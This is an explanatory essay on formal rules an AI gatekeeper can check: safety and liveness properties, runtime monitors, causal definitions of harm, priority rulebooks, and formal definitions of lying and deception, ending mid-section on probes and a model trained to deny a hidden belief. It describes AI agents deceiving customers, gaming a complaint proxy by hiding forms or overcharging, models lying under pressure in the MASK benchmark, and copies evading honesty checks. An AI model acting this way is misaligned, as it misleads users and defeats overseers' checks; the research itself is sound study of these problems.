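Replacing a proof with a bound gives up the certificate that a small program can check. If a predictor reports a risk of 3%, no comparably simple check can confirm that the risk is no higher under any plausible theory, so the predictor becomes part of the trusted base. The gatekeeper also has to accept some risk with every action it approves, whereas a proof can rule out a violation within its model.

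A bound on the probability of harm doesn't require anyone to choose one model in advance or list every possible outcome. A proof that spraying the orchard is safe would need a model in which the spray never kills a hive, and the owner has no good reason to believe such a model. A bound lets the gatekeeper act on inconclusive evidence, and the bound can become less strict as more hives survive. A proof is clearly better for a cap on refunds. For a new virus, a bound may be the only option anyone can attempt, but nobody has yet shown how to calculate one that is both reliable and low enough to permit useful work.

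## Which kinds of rule can a check on each action enforce?

A gatekeeper can enforce a cap on refunds because every breach happens at an identifiable payment, which the gatekeeper can refuse. But if the rule is that the shop must eventually answer every complaint, the gatekeeper has no action to block, because the shop might still reply tomorrow, however long a customer has waited, and so no single action ever breaks the rule.

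*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines this distinction precisely. It represents a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states (if the system stops, its last state repeats forever) and a rule as the set P of runs that obey it. Here σᵢ is the first i states of a run σ, α is any finite sequence of states, and β is any infinite one.

- A safety property says that something bad never happens. Every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation could obey it: if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.
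- A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. It is never too late to obey it: for every α there is some β with αβ ∈ P.

The refund cap is a safety property and the complaints rule is a liveness property. "Pay each approved refund exactly once" combines both, because the shop must never pay twice and must eventually pay. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule about single runs splits into a safety property and a liveness property. The two parts need different proofs. Safety can be proved by induction over a safe set. A liveness proof usually relies on a quantity that keeps shrinking and can't shrink forever, such as the number of complaints ahead of a given complaint in the queue.

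"Safety" is narrower here than in "guaranteed safe AI", where Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important requirements of any kind.

### Monitors that can only stop a system

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A monitor's decisions can depend only on the steps so far. If those steps break the rule, the monitor can't wait for a later step to repair the breach, because the program may end first. It must also detect each breach after a finite number of steps, which is impossible for a rule like "eventually reply".

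One of his examples, a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, would suit an AI agent well. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, but its designers have to identify every way of sending a message, and some may be well hidden. In another example, a customer pays for a service. The monitor can stop the paid seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can simply do nothing.

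The monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for access" is a safety property, since a breach occurs at a definite moment. But time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so halting can't prevent the breach. Halting would work if the rule limited the wait to a number of program steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps.

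Unlike these monitors, a gatekeeper with a world model can use predictions. If the model predicts that an action would lead to a missed deadline, the gatekeeper can refuse the action and start a fallback. Schneider excluded monitors with information about possible future steps and left open how much they could enforce.

### Monitors that change what happens

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), considered monitors that can also hold back actions and insert their own. Suppose an agent records a transfer of ten boxes between two warehouses by subtracting ten from one list, then adding ten to the other. The rule is that the total must be right whenever the agent stops. The first entry breaks the rule and the second repairs it, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to do so before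 the first entry. The stronger monitor holds that entry back, reports to the agent that it succeeded, and writes both entries once the second arrives. If the second never arrives, the lists stay unchanged.

Ligatti and his co-authors prove that this method works for rules they call renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when the run so far obeys it at infinitely many points. The monitor must also be able to decide whether a finite run obeys the rule, and doing nothing must obey it. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "anyone who does anything must eventually write an audit record".

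A check on each action cannot enforce the rule "Close every file you open." An agent could always open the next file before closing the last. Every file would eventually close, but at least one would always be open, so the monitor would hold the agent's work back forever.

Holding actions back has limited use for AI agents. A monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. Most payments and anything a robot does present the same problem, so the method mainly helps with drafts, files and databases. Inserting actions is more widely useful. For example, the shield on the water tank inserts an action when it keeps the valve open after the agent chooses to close it.

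### Rules that compare possible runs

Suppose a bank's agent decides on loans under the rule that an applicant's name must not affect the decision. The agent rejects Amira's application. Nothing in this run shows whether the agent broke the rule, because that depends on what it would have decided if the same application had carried another name.

Clarkson and Schneider named rules of this kind in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary rule is a set of permitted runs, and a system obeys it if every run of the system is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. "The mean response time over all runs is at most one second" is a hyperproperty because a run with slow responses may be acceptable if such runs are rare. The rule in the earlier coin-toss example is also a hyperproperty, because it concerns both rooms together.

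Blocking actions can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. It obeys the rule that its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the first two options are removed, the program always reveals the secret. Removing runs never violates an ordinary rule, which applies to each run separately.

Some hyperproperties can still be proved. Two runs are enough to refute the loan rule, if the applications differ only in the name and get different decisions. Clarkson and Schneider show that a rule of this kind can be proved as an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of two copies of the original. But the proof has to cover the agent itself, which checks on single actions don't require.

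The bank could instead enforce a stricter rule about single runs, such as "the agent never sees the name". Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks work this way. The agent might still guess the name from an address or a school, so the bank would have to remove those too, even though it has good reason to use some of that information.

### Sorting some fundamental rules

| Rule | Class | What a gatekeeper can do |
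| --- | --- | --- |
| Never exceed a spending cap | Safety | Refuse the payment |
| Stay inside a permitted area | Safety | Refuse a move unless the agent can still stop in time |
| Keep every promise eventually | Liveness | Nothing by refusal alone |
| Keep every promise by its deadline | Safety, but halting doesn't help | Refuse promises that the fallback couldn't keep |
| Treat like cases alike | Hyperproperty | Enforce a stricter rule, such as hiding the name |
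| Take no action after a shutdown order | Safety | Refuse everything |
| Do no harm | Depends on the definition | Compare each action with its alternatives in a causal model |

Promises are easier to enforce than other rules in their class, because making a promise is itself an action that the gatekeeper can block. Suppose a delivery agent wants to tell a customer that a parcel will arrive by Friday. The gatekeeper can block the message unless the fallback could book a courier in time. If it allows the message, it can then block any action that would use up the last courier. The safe set consists of the states in which the fallback can still keep every promise made so far.

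A rule that the agent must shut down when ordered looks easy to check, though on a moving vehicle it also needs a fallback. People may also want the agent not to influence whether they give the order. That rule is much harder to check because, like a rule to treat like cases alike, it requires a comparison, in this case with what people would have decided otherwise.

### When does an action harm someone?

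Most definitions of harm compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) show in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the simplest version fails. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels were about to attack the camp and would have killed everyone in it, so the simplest version implies that the drone didn't harm the refugees, which seems wrong.

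Their own definition uses a causal model, a set of equations that determine each fact from others. It also needs a utility u for each outcome, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility d, which is roughly what the person could reasonably expect. Doing x harms a person who ends up with outcome o if

1. u(o) < d, and
2. for some alternative x′ and some outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o), doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

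To test for causation, one replaces x with x′ in the model and checks whether o′ follows. One may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were.

In the drone example, B = 1 if the drone bombs the camp, S = 1 if the bomb kills the refugees, K = 1 if the rebels kill them, and D = 1 if they die. The equations are S = B, K = 1 − S (the rebels kill the refugees if the bomb doesn't), and D = 1 if S or K is 1. The actual values are B = 1, S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. Changing B to 0 makes K = 1, so D is still 1. But changing B to 0 while holding K at its actual value of 0 makes D = 0, so the bombing caused the deaths. If survival is the default and has utility 1, and death has utility 0, both conditions hold and the drone harmed the refugees.

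The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose a customer leaves no tip, which makes the waiter worse off than a tip would have. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default plausibly includes a tip, so the customer harms the waiter, whereas in much of Europe the default doesn't include a tip and the customer only fails to benefit the waiter. The causal model and the utilities can be identical in both places, so somebody has to choose the default, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for doing so. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can explain their disagreement as a difference over the default. The flexibility suits a gatekeeper less well, because a gatekeeper has to apply some default before people have settled that disagreement.

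A case about a self-driving car shows how people can disagree even when they all accept the definition. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. It is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so there isn't enough time to hand him control. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers an injury with utility 0.5, on a scale where hitting the vehicle is 0 and no injury is 1.

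Suppose the car could only steer into the fence or carry on. If we hold fixed that it didn't hit the vehicle, carrying on would have left Bob unhurt, so by the definition, steering into the fence harmed him. The paper therefore adds a stricter notion, under which an action strictly harms someone only if the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have been at least as good for them. Carrying on would have been worse, so the manufacturer can say that the car didn't strictly harm Bob. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have swerved around the vehicle. The car did strictly harm him if the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, but the definition can't settle either question.

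This definition is also hard for a gatekeeper to use, because it is written for an action in a known situation and a gatekeeper has to apply it beforehand to every situation that might hold. Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little because the relevant models will be small. That seems reasonable for a model of one crash, but not for a model of an agent whose emails reach thousands of people.

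### Measuring harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure an action's expected harm by comparing it with a default action rather than a default utility. Consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while that of the first is zero. A gatekeeper can't distinguish the treatments by survival rate alone, so it would need a causal model to prefer the first.

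Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can never do harm under this definition. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction counts as having harmed nobody, although the patient is worse off because of the doctor. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related measure for agents that make a series of decisions: the proportion of people whom an action leaves worse off than an alternative would have. That proportion can be large even if the action is better on average.

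Comparing actions in pairs can also produce a cycle, such as A ranking above B, B above C, and C above A. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with tuberculosis in *Counterfactual Harm*, ranking outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
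| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

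Sawant and Stensrud would compare average utility instead, which always gives a consistent ranking. If the ranks are used as utilities, all three options average 3.5. However, average utility can't distinguish the two treatments that both leave 80% alive, which is the distinction Richens and colleagues wanted to capture. A gatekeeper could avoid the circle by keeping its default fixed. If it compared everything with no treatment, it would never approve the weak antibiotics. Resetting the default to the agent's last action is riskier, because a series of actions that each pass the test can leave things worse than they were at the start.

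### Proxies and stricter rules

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications in eight levels, as they do world models. Level 0 has no specification. At Level 1, people judge the system, and at Level 2, a black-box AI interprets a rule written in ordinary language. Level 3 rules are formal, handwritten, and limited to certain properties, such as the refund cap. Level 4 rules are written in logic, but neural networks define some of the terms, such as "injured". At Level 5, AI writes the parts of a rule and people audit all of them. Level 6 rules are handwritten and comprehensive, and Level 7 would cover everything people might want in every context.

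"Do no harm" belongs near the top of the scale, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by Beckers and others as a partial attempt to write it by hand. A Level 4 version is easier to imagine, but the proof would show only that the network never classifies anything in the model as an injury, which doesn't guarantee that nobody gets hurt.

A rule that replaces harm with something easier to measure can allow the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose a company's support agent may take only actions that lead to no complaint within 30 days. Complaints are a fair guide to harm as long as nobody is trying to avoid them. An agent that searches for profitable actions under this rule may make the complaints form hard to find, or overcharge customers who never check their bills. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A formal proof that the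 agent follows the rule would not prevent this, because the overcharging satisfies the rule.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. This helps when the agent's goal is to satisfy the rule, but it helps less when the agent has another goal that the rule obstructs.

A safer replacement is a conservative rule, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, a robot arm might have to stand still whenever anyone is within its reach. This guarantees that the arm never strikes anyone, and the verifier needs no definition of injury, but the arm also can't hand anyone a tool. Schneider's theory supports this approach because a monitor that enforces a stricter safety property also enforces every weaker rule that follows from it. The strictest rule forbids everything. A conservative rule also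 covers only the kinds of harm its writers anticipated, so the arm could still drop a heavy part that later falls on someone.

Refusing bad actions doesn't guarantee that the agent will find good ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports one in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This single result needs replication, but it suggests that a check that misses a few actions can fail on most tasks.

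### When rules conflict

In the case of Bob's car, "never harm anyone" forbids both steering into the fence and carrying on. A gatekeeper that permits only compliant actions would block both, and the car would meanwhile hit the vehicle.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a way to handle such cases for self-driving cars at nuTonomy, which they describe in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. The score for a 45 km/h speed limit could be the number of seconds spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. The score for a rule against hitting people could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision at least brakes as hard as it can.

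A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, y violates some higher-ranked rule more than x does. If the order ranks every pair of rules, outcomes are compared on the top rule first, and each lower rule is used only to break ties.

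If an obstacle blocks part of the lane, the car can wait behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or keep its distance by crossing the lane marking. If "don't stay blocked" ranks above both "stay in lane" and "keep clear of obstacles", waiting is the worst choice. As long as the other two rules aren't ranked against each other, the car may pass either way. A country can settle which way by ranking one of them above the other. Adding priorities, merging rules of equal rank and adding new rules at the bottom provably never reverse a strict preference that the rulebook already contains, so national or local rules can build on a shared base.

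When every option breaks a rule, a car that follows a rulebook takes the least bad one. The verifier then can't prove that the action obeys the rules, only that no available action ranks higher in the model. Because the ranking applies to single outcomes, someone also has to decide how to compare actions with several possible outcomes, for instance by the worst outcome of each.

The order of priority among rules can reflect a contested moral choice. In one example, a car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other. A rulebook that ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above everything else makes the car hit the obstacle. Taken literally, the same ranking would have the car accept a terrible crash that was someone else's fault rather than a minor one that was its own. This happens because, under any strict ranking, the smallest improvement on a higher rule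 outweighs any loss on a lower one.

If an agent is allowed to choose the least bad option, a hostile agent might also create an emergency in which the action it wants is the least bad. The defence is to use the ranking only after the model has failed. In normal operation, the gatekeeper keeps the agent inside the safe set, so the agent can't bring about a conflict that the model predicts. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, a rulebook covers the situations the designers planned for, and the backup's shorter list of rules covers all others.

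An agent could satisfy all of Weld and Etzioni's constraints by doing nothing, but doing nothing can break a rule that requires action. If the shop must also pay every valid refund on the same day, somebody has to decide in advance whether that rule or the £500 cap takes priority when they conflict.

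## Can honesty be stated as a property that a machine can check?

A machine can check whether a statement matches a record, but most definitions of lying also depend on what the speaker believes and intends, which the record doesn't show. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for an AI that "never lies", which could mean any of several rules, and an ordinary message can satisfy one while breaking another.

Suppose the online shop's agent tells a customer, "Your refund has been sent." The refund is in a queue and won't go out for two weeks. The agent has seen the queue but says this so that the customer will stop asking.

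### Four candidate rules

Let A be the agent, C the customer and p the claim that the refund has been sent. Say(p) means the agent tells the customer p, and Bel(C, p) means the customer believes p. Int(A, q) means the agent intends to make q true, and Can(A, q) means the agent is able to make q true.

| Rule | Formula | What the verifier has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth: say only what is true | Say(p) → p | Whether the refund has gone out |
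| Belief: don't assert what you believe is false | Say(p) → ¬Bel(A, ¬p) | What the agent believes |
| Intention: don't try to create a false belief | ¬(Bel(A, ¬p) ∧ Int(A, Bel(C, p))) | What the agent believes and what it is trying to achieve |
| Candour: don't leave a false belief you could have prevented | ¬(¬p ∧ Bel(C, p) ∧ Can(A, ¬Bel(C, p))) | The facts, what the customer believes, and how each possible message would change that |

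A gatekeeper can only apply the truth rule by checking a message against its world model. If the payment company hasn't yet confirmed a refund, the model allows for both "sent" and "not sent", so the gatekeeper has to block a message saying the refund was sent, even if it's true.

Terms such as Bel and Int come from modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for belief, intention and similar notions. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compares several logical definitions of lying with the conditions most philosophers accept: a statement, somebody to hear it, a speaker who believes it is false, and an intention to deceive. A lie doesn't need to succeed, so an estate agent's deliberately false claim about a parquet floor is still a lie if the customer is a carpenter and isn't fooled.

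Of the three definitions of lying that Heidenreich examines most closely, only one meets all these conditions. Sakama and co-authors proposed it in 2010, and in the notation above it reads

Say(p) ∧ Bel(A, ¬p) ∧ Int(A, Bel(C, p)).

An earlier definition by Caminada leaves out the listener and the intention. In another, by O'Neill, the speaker intends only for the listener to think that the speaker believes p.

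None of these formulas requires p to be false. If the payment company sent the refund a minute ago and the agent doesn't know, "Your refund has been sent" is true but still a lie, which the belief rule forbids even though the truth rule allows it.

Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a statement. The deceiver only has to supply some evidence for the false conclusion, which an estate agent can do by dressing like an expert.

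### One message in five versions

The lie about the refund has four close relatives:

- In an honest mistake, the payment system has wrongly marked the refund as sent, and the agent passes this on.
- A misleading truth would be "I approved your refund this morning, and most refunds arrive within two days of approval." Both halves are true, but the agent knows that this refund will take two weeks.
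- In an omission, the customer writes, "Now that my refund is on its way, could you change my address?" The agent changes the address and doesn't mention the refund.
- In a joke, the customer can see that the refund is queued and asks whether the shop sends money by pigeon. The agent replies, "Yes, your refund has been sent, and the pigeon looks keen."

| Version | Truth rule | Belief rule | Intention rule | Candour rule |
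| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Honest mistake | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Misleading truth | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Omission | Allows | Allows | Blocks if the agent stays silent in order to mislead | Blocks |
| Joke | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

As a test of honesty, the truth rule gives the right result only for the lie. The shop may still want to block the honest mistake, because a customer who plans around money that isn't coming is just as badly off when the agent is sincere. The belief rule correctly allows the honest mistake but repeats the truth rule's other errors.

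The intention rule comes closest to what people usually mean by honesty, but it works only if somebody can find out why the agent stayed silent. The candour rule blocks the honest mistake because the agent was able to say "queued", even though it had no reason to. Adding the condition Bel(A, ¬p) would fix this, but the verifier would then need to know the agent's beliefs as well. The shop would also have to limit the candour rule to certain subjects, or the agent would have to correct everything its customers are wrong about.

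Agents that deceive may often do so with true statements. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports on a computer game character designed to deceive, which used true statements and selective framing instead of fabrication in 95.8% of cases. A fact-checker would have missed nearly all of this character's deceptions, though the figure may not carry over to agents not designed to deceive.

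### Checking the statement instead of the speaker

An agent might also say "sent" without having looked at the record. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for this kind of indifference to the truth, and Caminada's formula for it is

Say(p) ∧ ¬Bel(A, p) ∧ ¬Bel(A, ¬p).

The belief rule in the table allows bullshit, because the agent doesn't believe that the statement is false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) rules out bullshit with a stricter definition of honesty, Say(p) → Bel(A, p), which means that the agent says only what it believes.

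Even the strict version has a loophole. Suppose training rewards the agent when customers stop complaining and penalizes it for saying what it doesn't believe. The agent then does best if it comes to believe, falsely, that refunds go out at once. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". They would rather require truthfulness, which people can verify without knowing what the AI believes. They also consider truthfulness more demanding, since a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest, while an honest one can be wrong about many things.

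No system can be right about everything, so "Truthful AI" proposes a weaker standard, that AI avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Reporting a payment as "sent" without a lookup that takes a fraction of a second would be negligent, but relying on a payment system that is nearly always right probably wouldn't be. The paper rejects a standard based on damage because tracing the consequences of a statement takes a lot of work and some victims never learn that anyone deceived them.

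Evans and colleagues' proposal requires somebody to decide what is true, and they worry that political interests could capture whatever body does so. That isn't much of a concern when an agent reports the status of a refund, but it would be when an agent answers questions about history or medicine. A truthfulness requirement also permits statements that are true but misleading, unless it covers what they imply.

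### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

Another approach keeps belief and intention in the rule but defines them by how an agent acts. Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt published the best-known definition of this kind in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates that definition and implements it as a program.

The definition applies to a structural causal game, which is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. A "setting" fixes the outcome of every chance event. Once the setting and the players' policies are known, so is everything else that happens. The definition has three parts:

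- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.
- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if some other policy would have been at least as good for it, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.
- Agent S deceives agent T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ.

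In their main example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which, but T doesn't. S then defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

If S always defends, T's best response is to attack only when S retreats. S then averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. If S instead followed the honest policy of retreating when weak, T would attack whenever S retreated, and S would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. S therefore scores slightly higher by bluffing.

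To test for intention, we hold T's decision fixed at "don't attack" and compare the policies again. The honest policy now earns 3 points in every case, more than the 2.9 from bluffing. S would have no reason to bluff if T were going to hold back anyway, so S bluffs to make T hold back.

When S is weak, T also falsely believes that S is strong. T holds back, as it would if it saw that S was strong, and it would attack if it saw that S was weak. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the definition it doesn't believe that it is strong. All three conditions for deception hold.

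The refund message can have the same structure. Suppose nine refunds in ten go out immediately and the rest are queued, and customers complain only if the agent says "queued". The agent gets 2 points when a customer doesn't complain and 1 point for an accurate report. Always saying "sent" earns 2.9 points on average, and accurate reporting earns 2.8. If customers never complained, accurate reporting would earn 3 points, and always saying "sent" would still earn 2.9. The agent therefore deceives every customer whose refund is in the queue.

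The definition also handles the other versions well. In the honest mistake, the agent's message depends on what the record shows, so the agent believes the refund has gone out and doesn't deceive anyone. The misleading truth and the omission can count as deception, because the definition covers any action that passes the tests, not only false statements. The joke doesn't count, since the customer knows the refund is queued and acts accordingly.

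### Testing the definition on games and on GPT-4

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that goes through every setting of a game and reports whether a policy is deceptive in any of them. They used it as a shield during training. The learner starts with a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better one only if the new policy passes the check. They compared the shield with an older method that stops the learner from taking into account how its actions affect the other player.

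Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game. In a second game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to T, who bets on the number. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if T picks a particular wrong number. The shielded learner found the best honest policy here too. With the older method, S learned nothing, because it can score only by influencing T. This is an advantage for the shield, since an agent that talks to customers is useful only if it can influence what they think.

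The games are tiny, though. Each has one round, T's policy never changes, and the program can list every setting, which it couldn't do for a conversation in English. The method also needs an honest policy to start from.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, applied the same idea of intention, which separates aims from side effects, to language models. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

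One can "guarantee" an outcome to a language model by adding a sentence to the prompt. A user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin unless they were allergic. By the definition, this change in advice means that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get an ambulance called.

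In another test, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, but more likely the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about. It is hard to write a sentence that tells the model one outcome is already settled without changing anything else the model reacts to.

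### What the behavioural definition misses

Ward and colleagues prove that intention inferred from behaviour matches intention defined by the agent's beliefs and goals, but only for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the definition to be useful. The translation example suggests caution, especially if a gatekeeper would block messages on this basis.

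The definition can also miss lies. Suppose a customer would have waited two weeks without complaint even if they had known about the queue. Their behaviour doesn't depend on whether the refund has gone out, so by the definition they have no belief about it and nobody can deceive them about it. Most people would still say the agent lied to this customer.

The three conditions can also wrongly count an agent as deceptive, because they don't require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose the customer's bank has wrongly told them that the refund has arrived. The shop's agent knows it hasn't but says nothing, and offers a £5 voucher to keep the customer from complaining about the slow service. If the customer would have complained without the voucher, and would also have complained had they known about the queue, all three conditions seem to hold. The agent has not been fully candid, but the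 false belief came from the bank. Heidenreich describes a philosophical condition that excludes such cases by requiring the deceiver to supply the evidence on which the victim relies.

Even where the definition gives the right answer, a gatekeeper would struggle to use it. It would need to know what the agent gains from each outcome, what else the agent could have done, and how the customer would react to every possible message. Predicting those reactions requires a sound model of human psychology, which nobody has. The check also compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so, like a hyperproperty, it can't be decided from the message alone.

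Some researchers define deception without referring to intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines it as misrepresenting the truth in a way that can influence the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The definition leaves out intention because researchers haven't settled whether the concept is useful for language models.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that such definitions leave out why a system produces a misleading output. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and conceal the trade, which looks like deception even though the program does not select concealment for its misleading effect. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that strongly favours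 the truthful answer can still occasionally produce a false one. To show that misleading the user plays a causal role, Shkolnikov would test whether the model favours a false answer more when the falsehood brings an advantage.

This distinction matters for judging whether a model is scheming, but it matters less to a gatekeeper deciding whether to let one message through. A false "Your refund has been sent" misinforms the customer just as much if the model produced it at random.

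### Asking a model what it believes

Checking the belief and intention rules requires access to what the agent believes. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem for a rule that a chatbot may never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying that rule would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from an AI system, which is difficult when nobody can read the system's internal workings. They say a rule against lying has similar problems.

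Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose the shop trains a second program to read the agent's internal state and report whether the refund has gone out. People can label a training example only if they can find out the answer themselves. A program that reports the information in the agent's internal state would fit these examples, but so would one that predicts what a human checker would conclude from the records. The two programs give different answers only when the records mislead the checker but the agent's internal state is correct, and the shop most needs the report in those cases. People can't label such cases correctly, so more training data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

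A simpler method is to ask the model what it believes when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this with 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask the model a factual question three times without any pressure, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no question. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. They also give the model a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement. Another AI extracts the claim from each response, and a program counts a lie if the claim under pressure contradicts the belief.

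Among the ten models in Ren and colleagues' main comparison, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. They deliberately excluded omissions from the study.

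Some later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the highest honesty scores are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95.3%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 49%. The score is the share of responses that aren't lies, including evasive answers and responses to questions on which the model has no clear belief. Those two groups make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, and a model that always evaded would score 100%.

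A gatekeeper could use this method before releasing a message such as "Your refund has been sent". It could show a fresh copy of the agent the same record, without any mention of complaints or targets, and ask whether the refund has been sent. If the copy answers no, the gatekeeper blocks the message. This should catch an agent that lies under pressure, but not one whose copies all tell the same lie because they recognise the question as a check.

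Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that tests of this kind always label lies correctly. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a piece of fiction that described its own posture and steady voice. It is hard to say whether a model that treats a prompt as a story is lying, since a novelist who does the same is not.

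A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had probably changed its belief about its identity. Similarly, if the instructions for the shop's agent state that all refunds go out on the day of the request, the agent may sincerely say "sent", and a copy with the same instructions would give the same answer to a neutral question.

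### Lie detectors inside the network

Other researchers look for signs of lying inside the network. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers passing through the network while it produces an answer. To test a probe, they need examples in which a model's answer contradicts its beliefs, and identifying those examples already requires a kind of lie detection.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to avoid this problem by training 13 models to hide something. One of them believes every user is female. When it translates a user's sentence into French, it reasons in its chain of thought that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reminds itself to deny this belief and then says it has no information.

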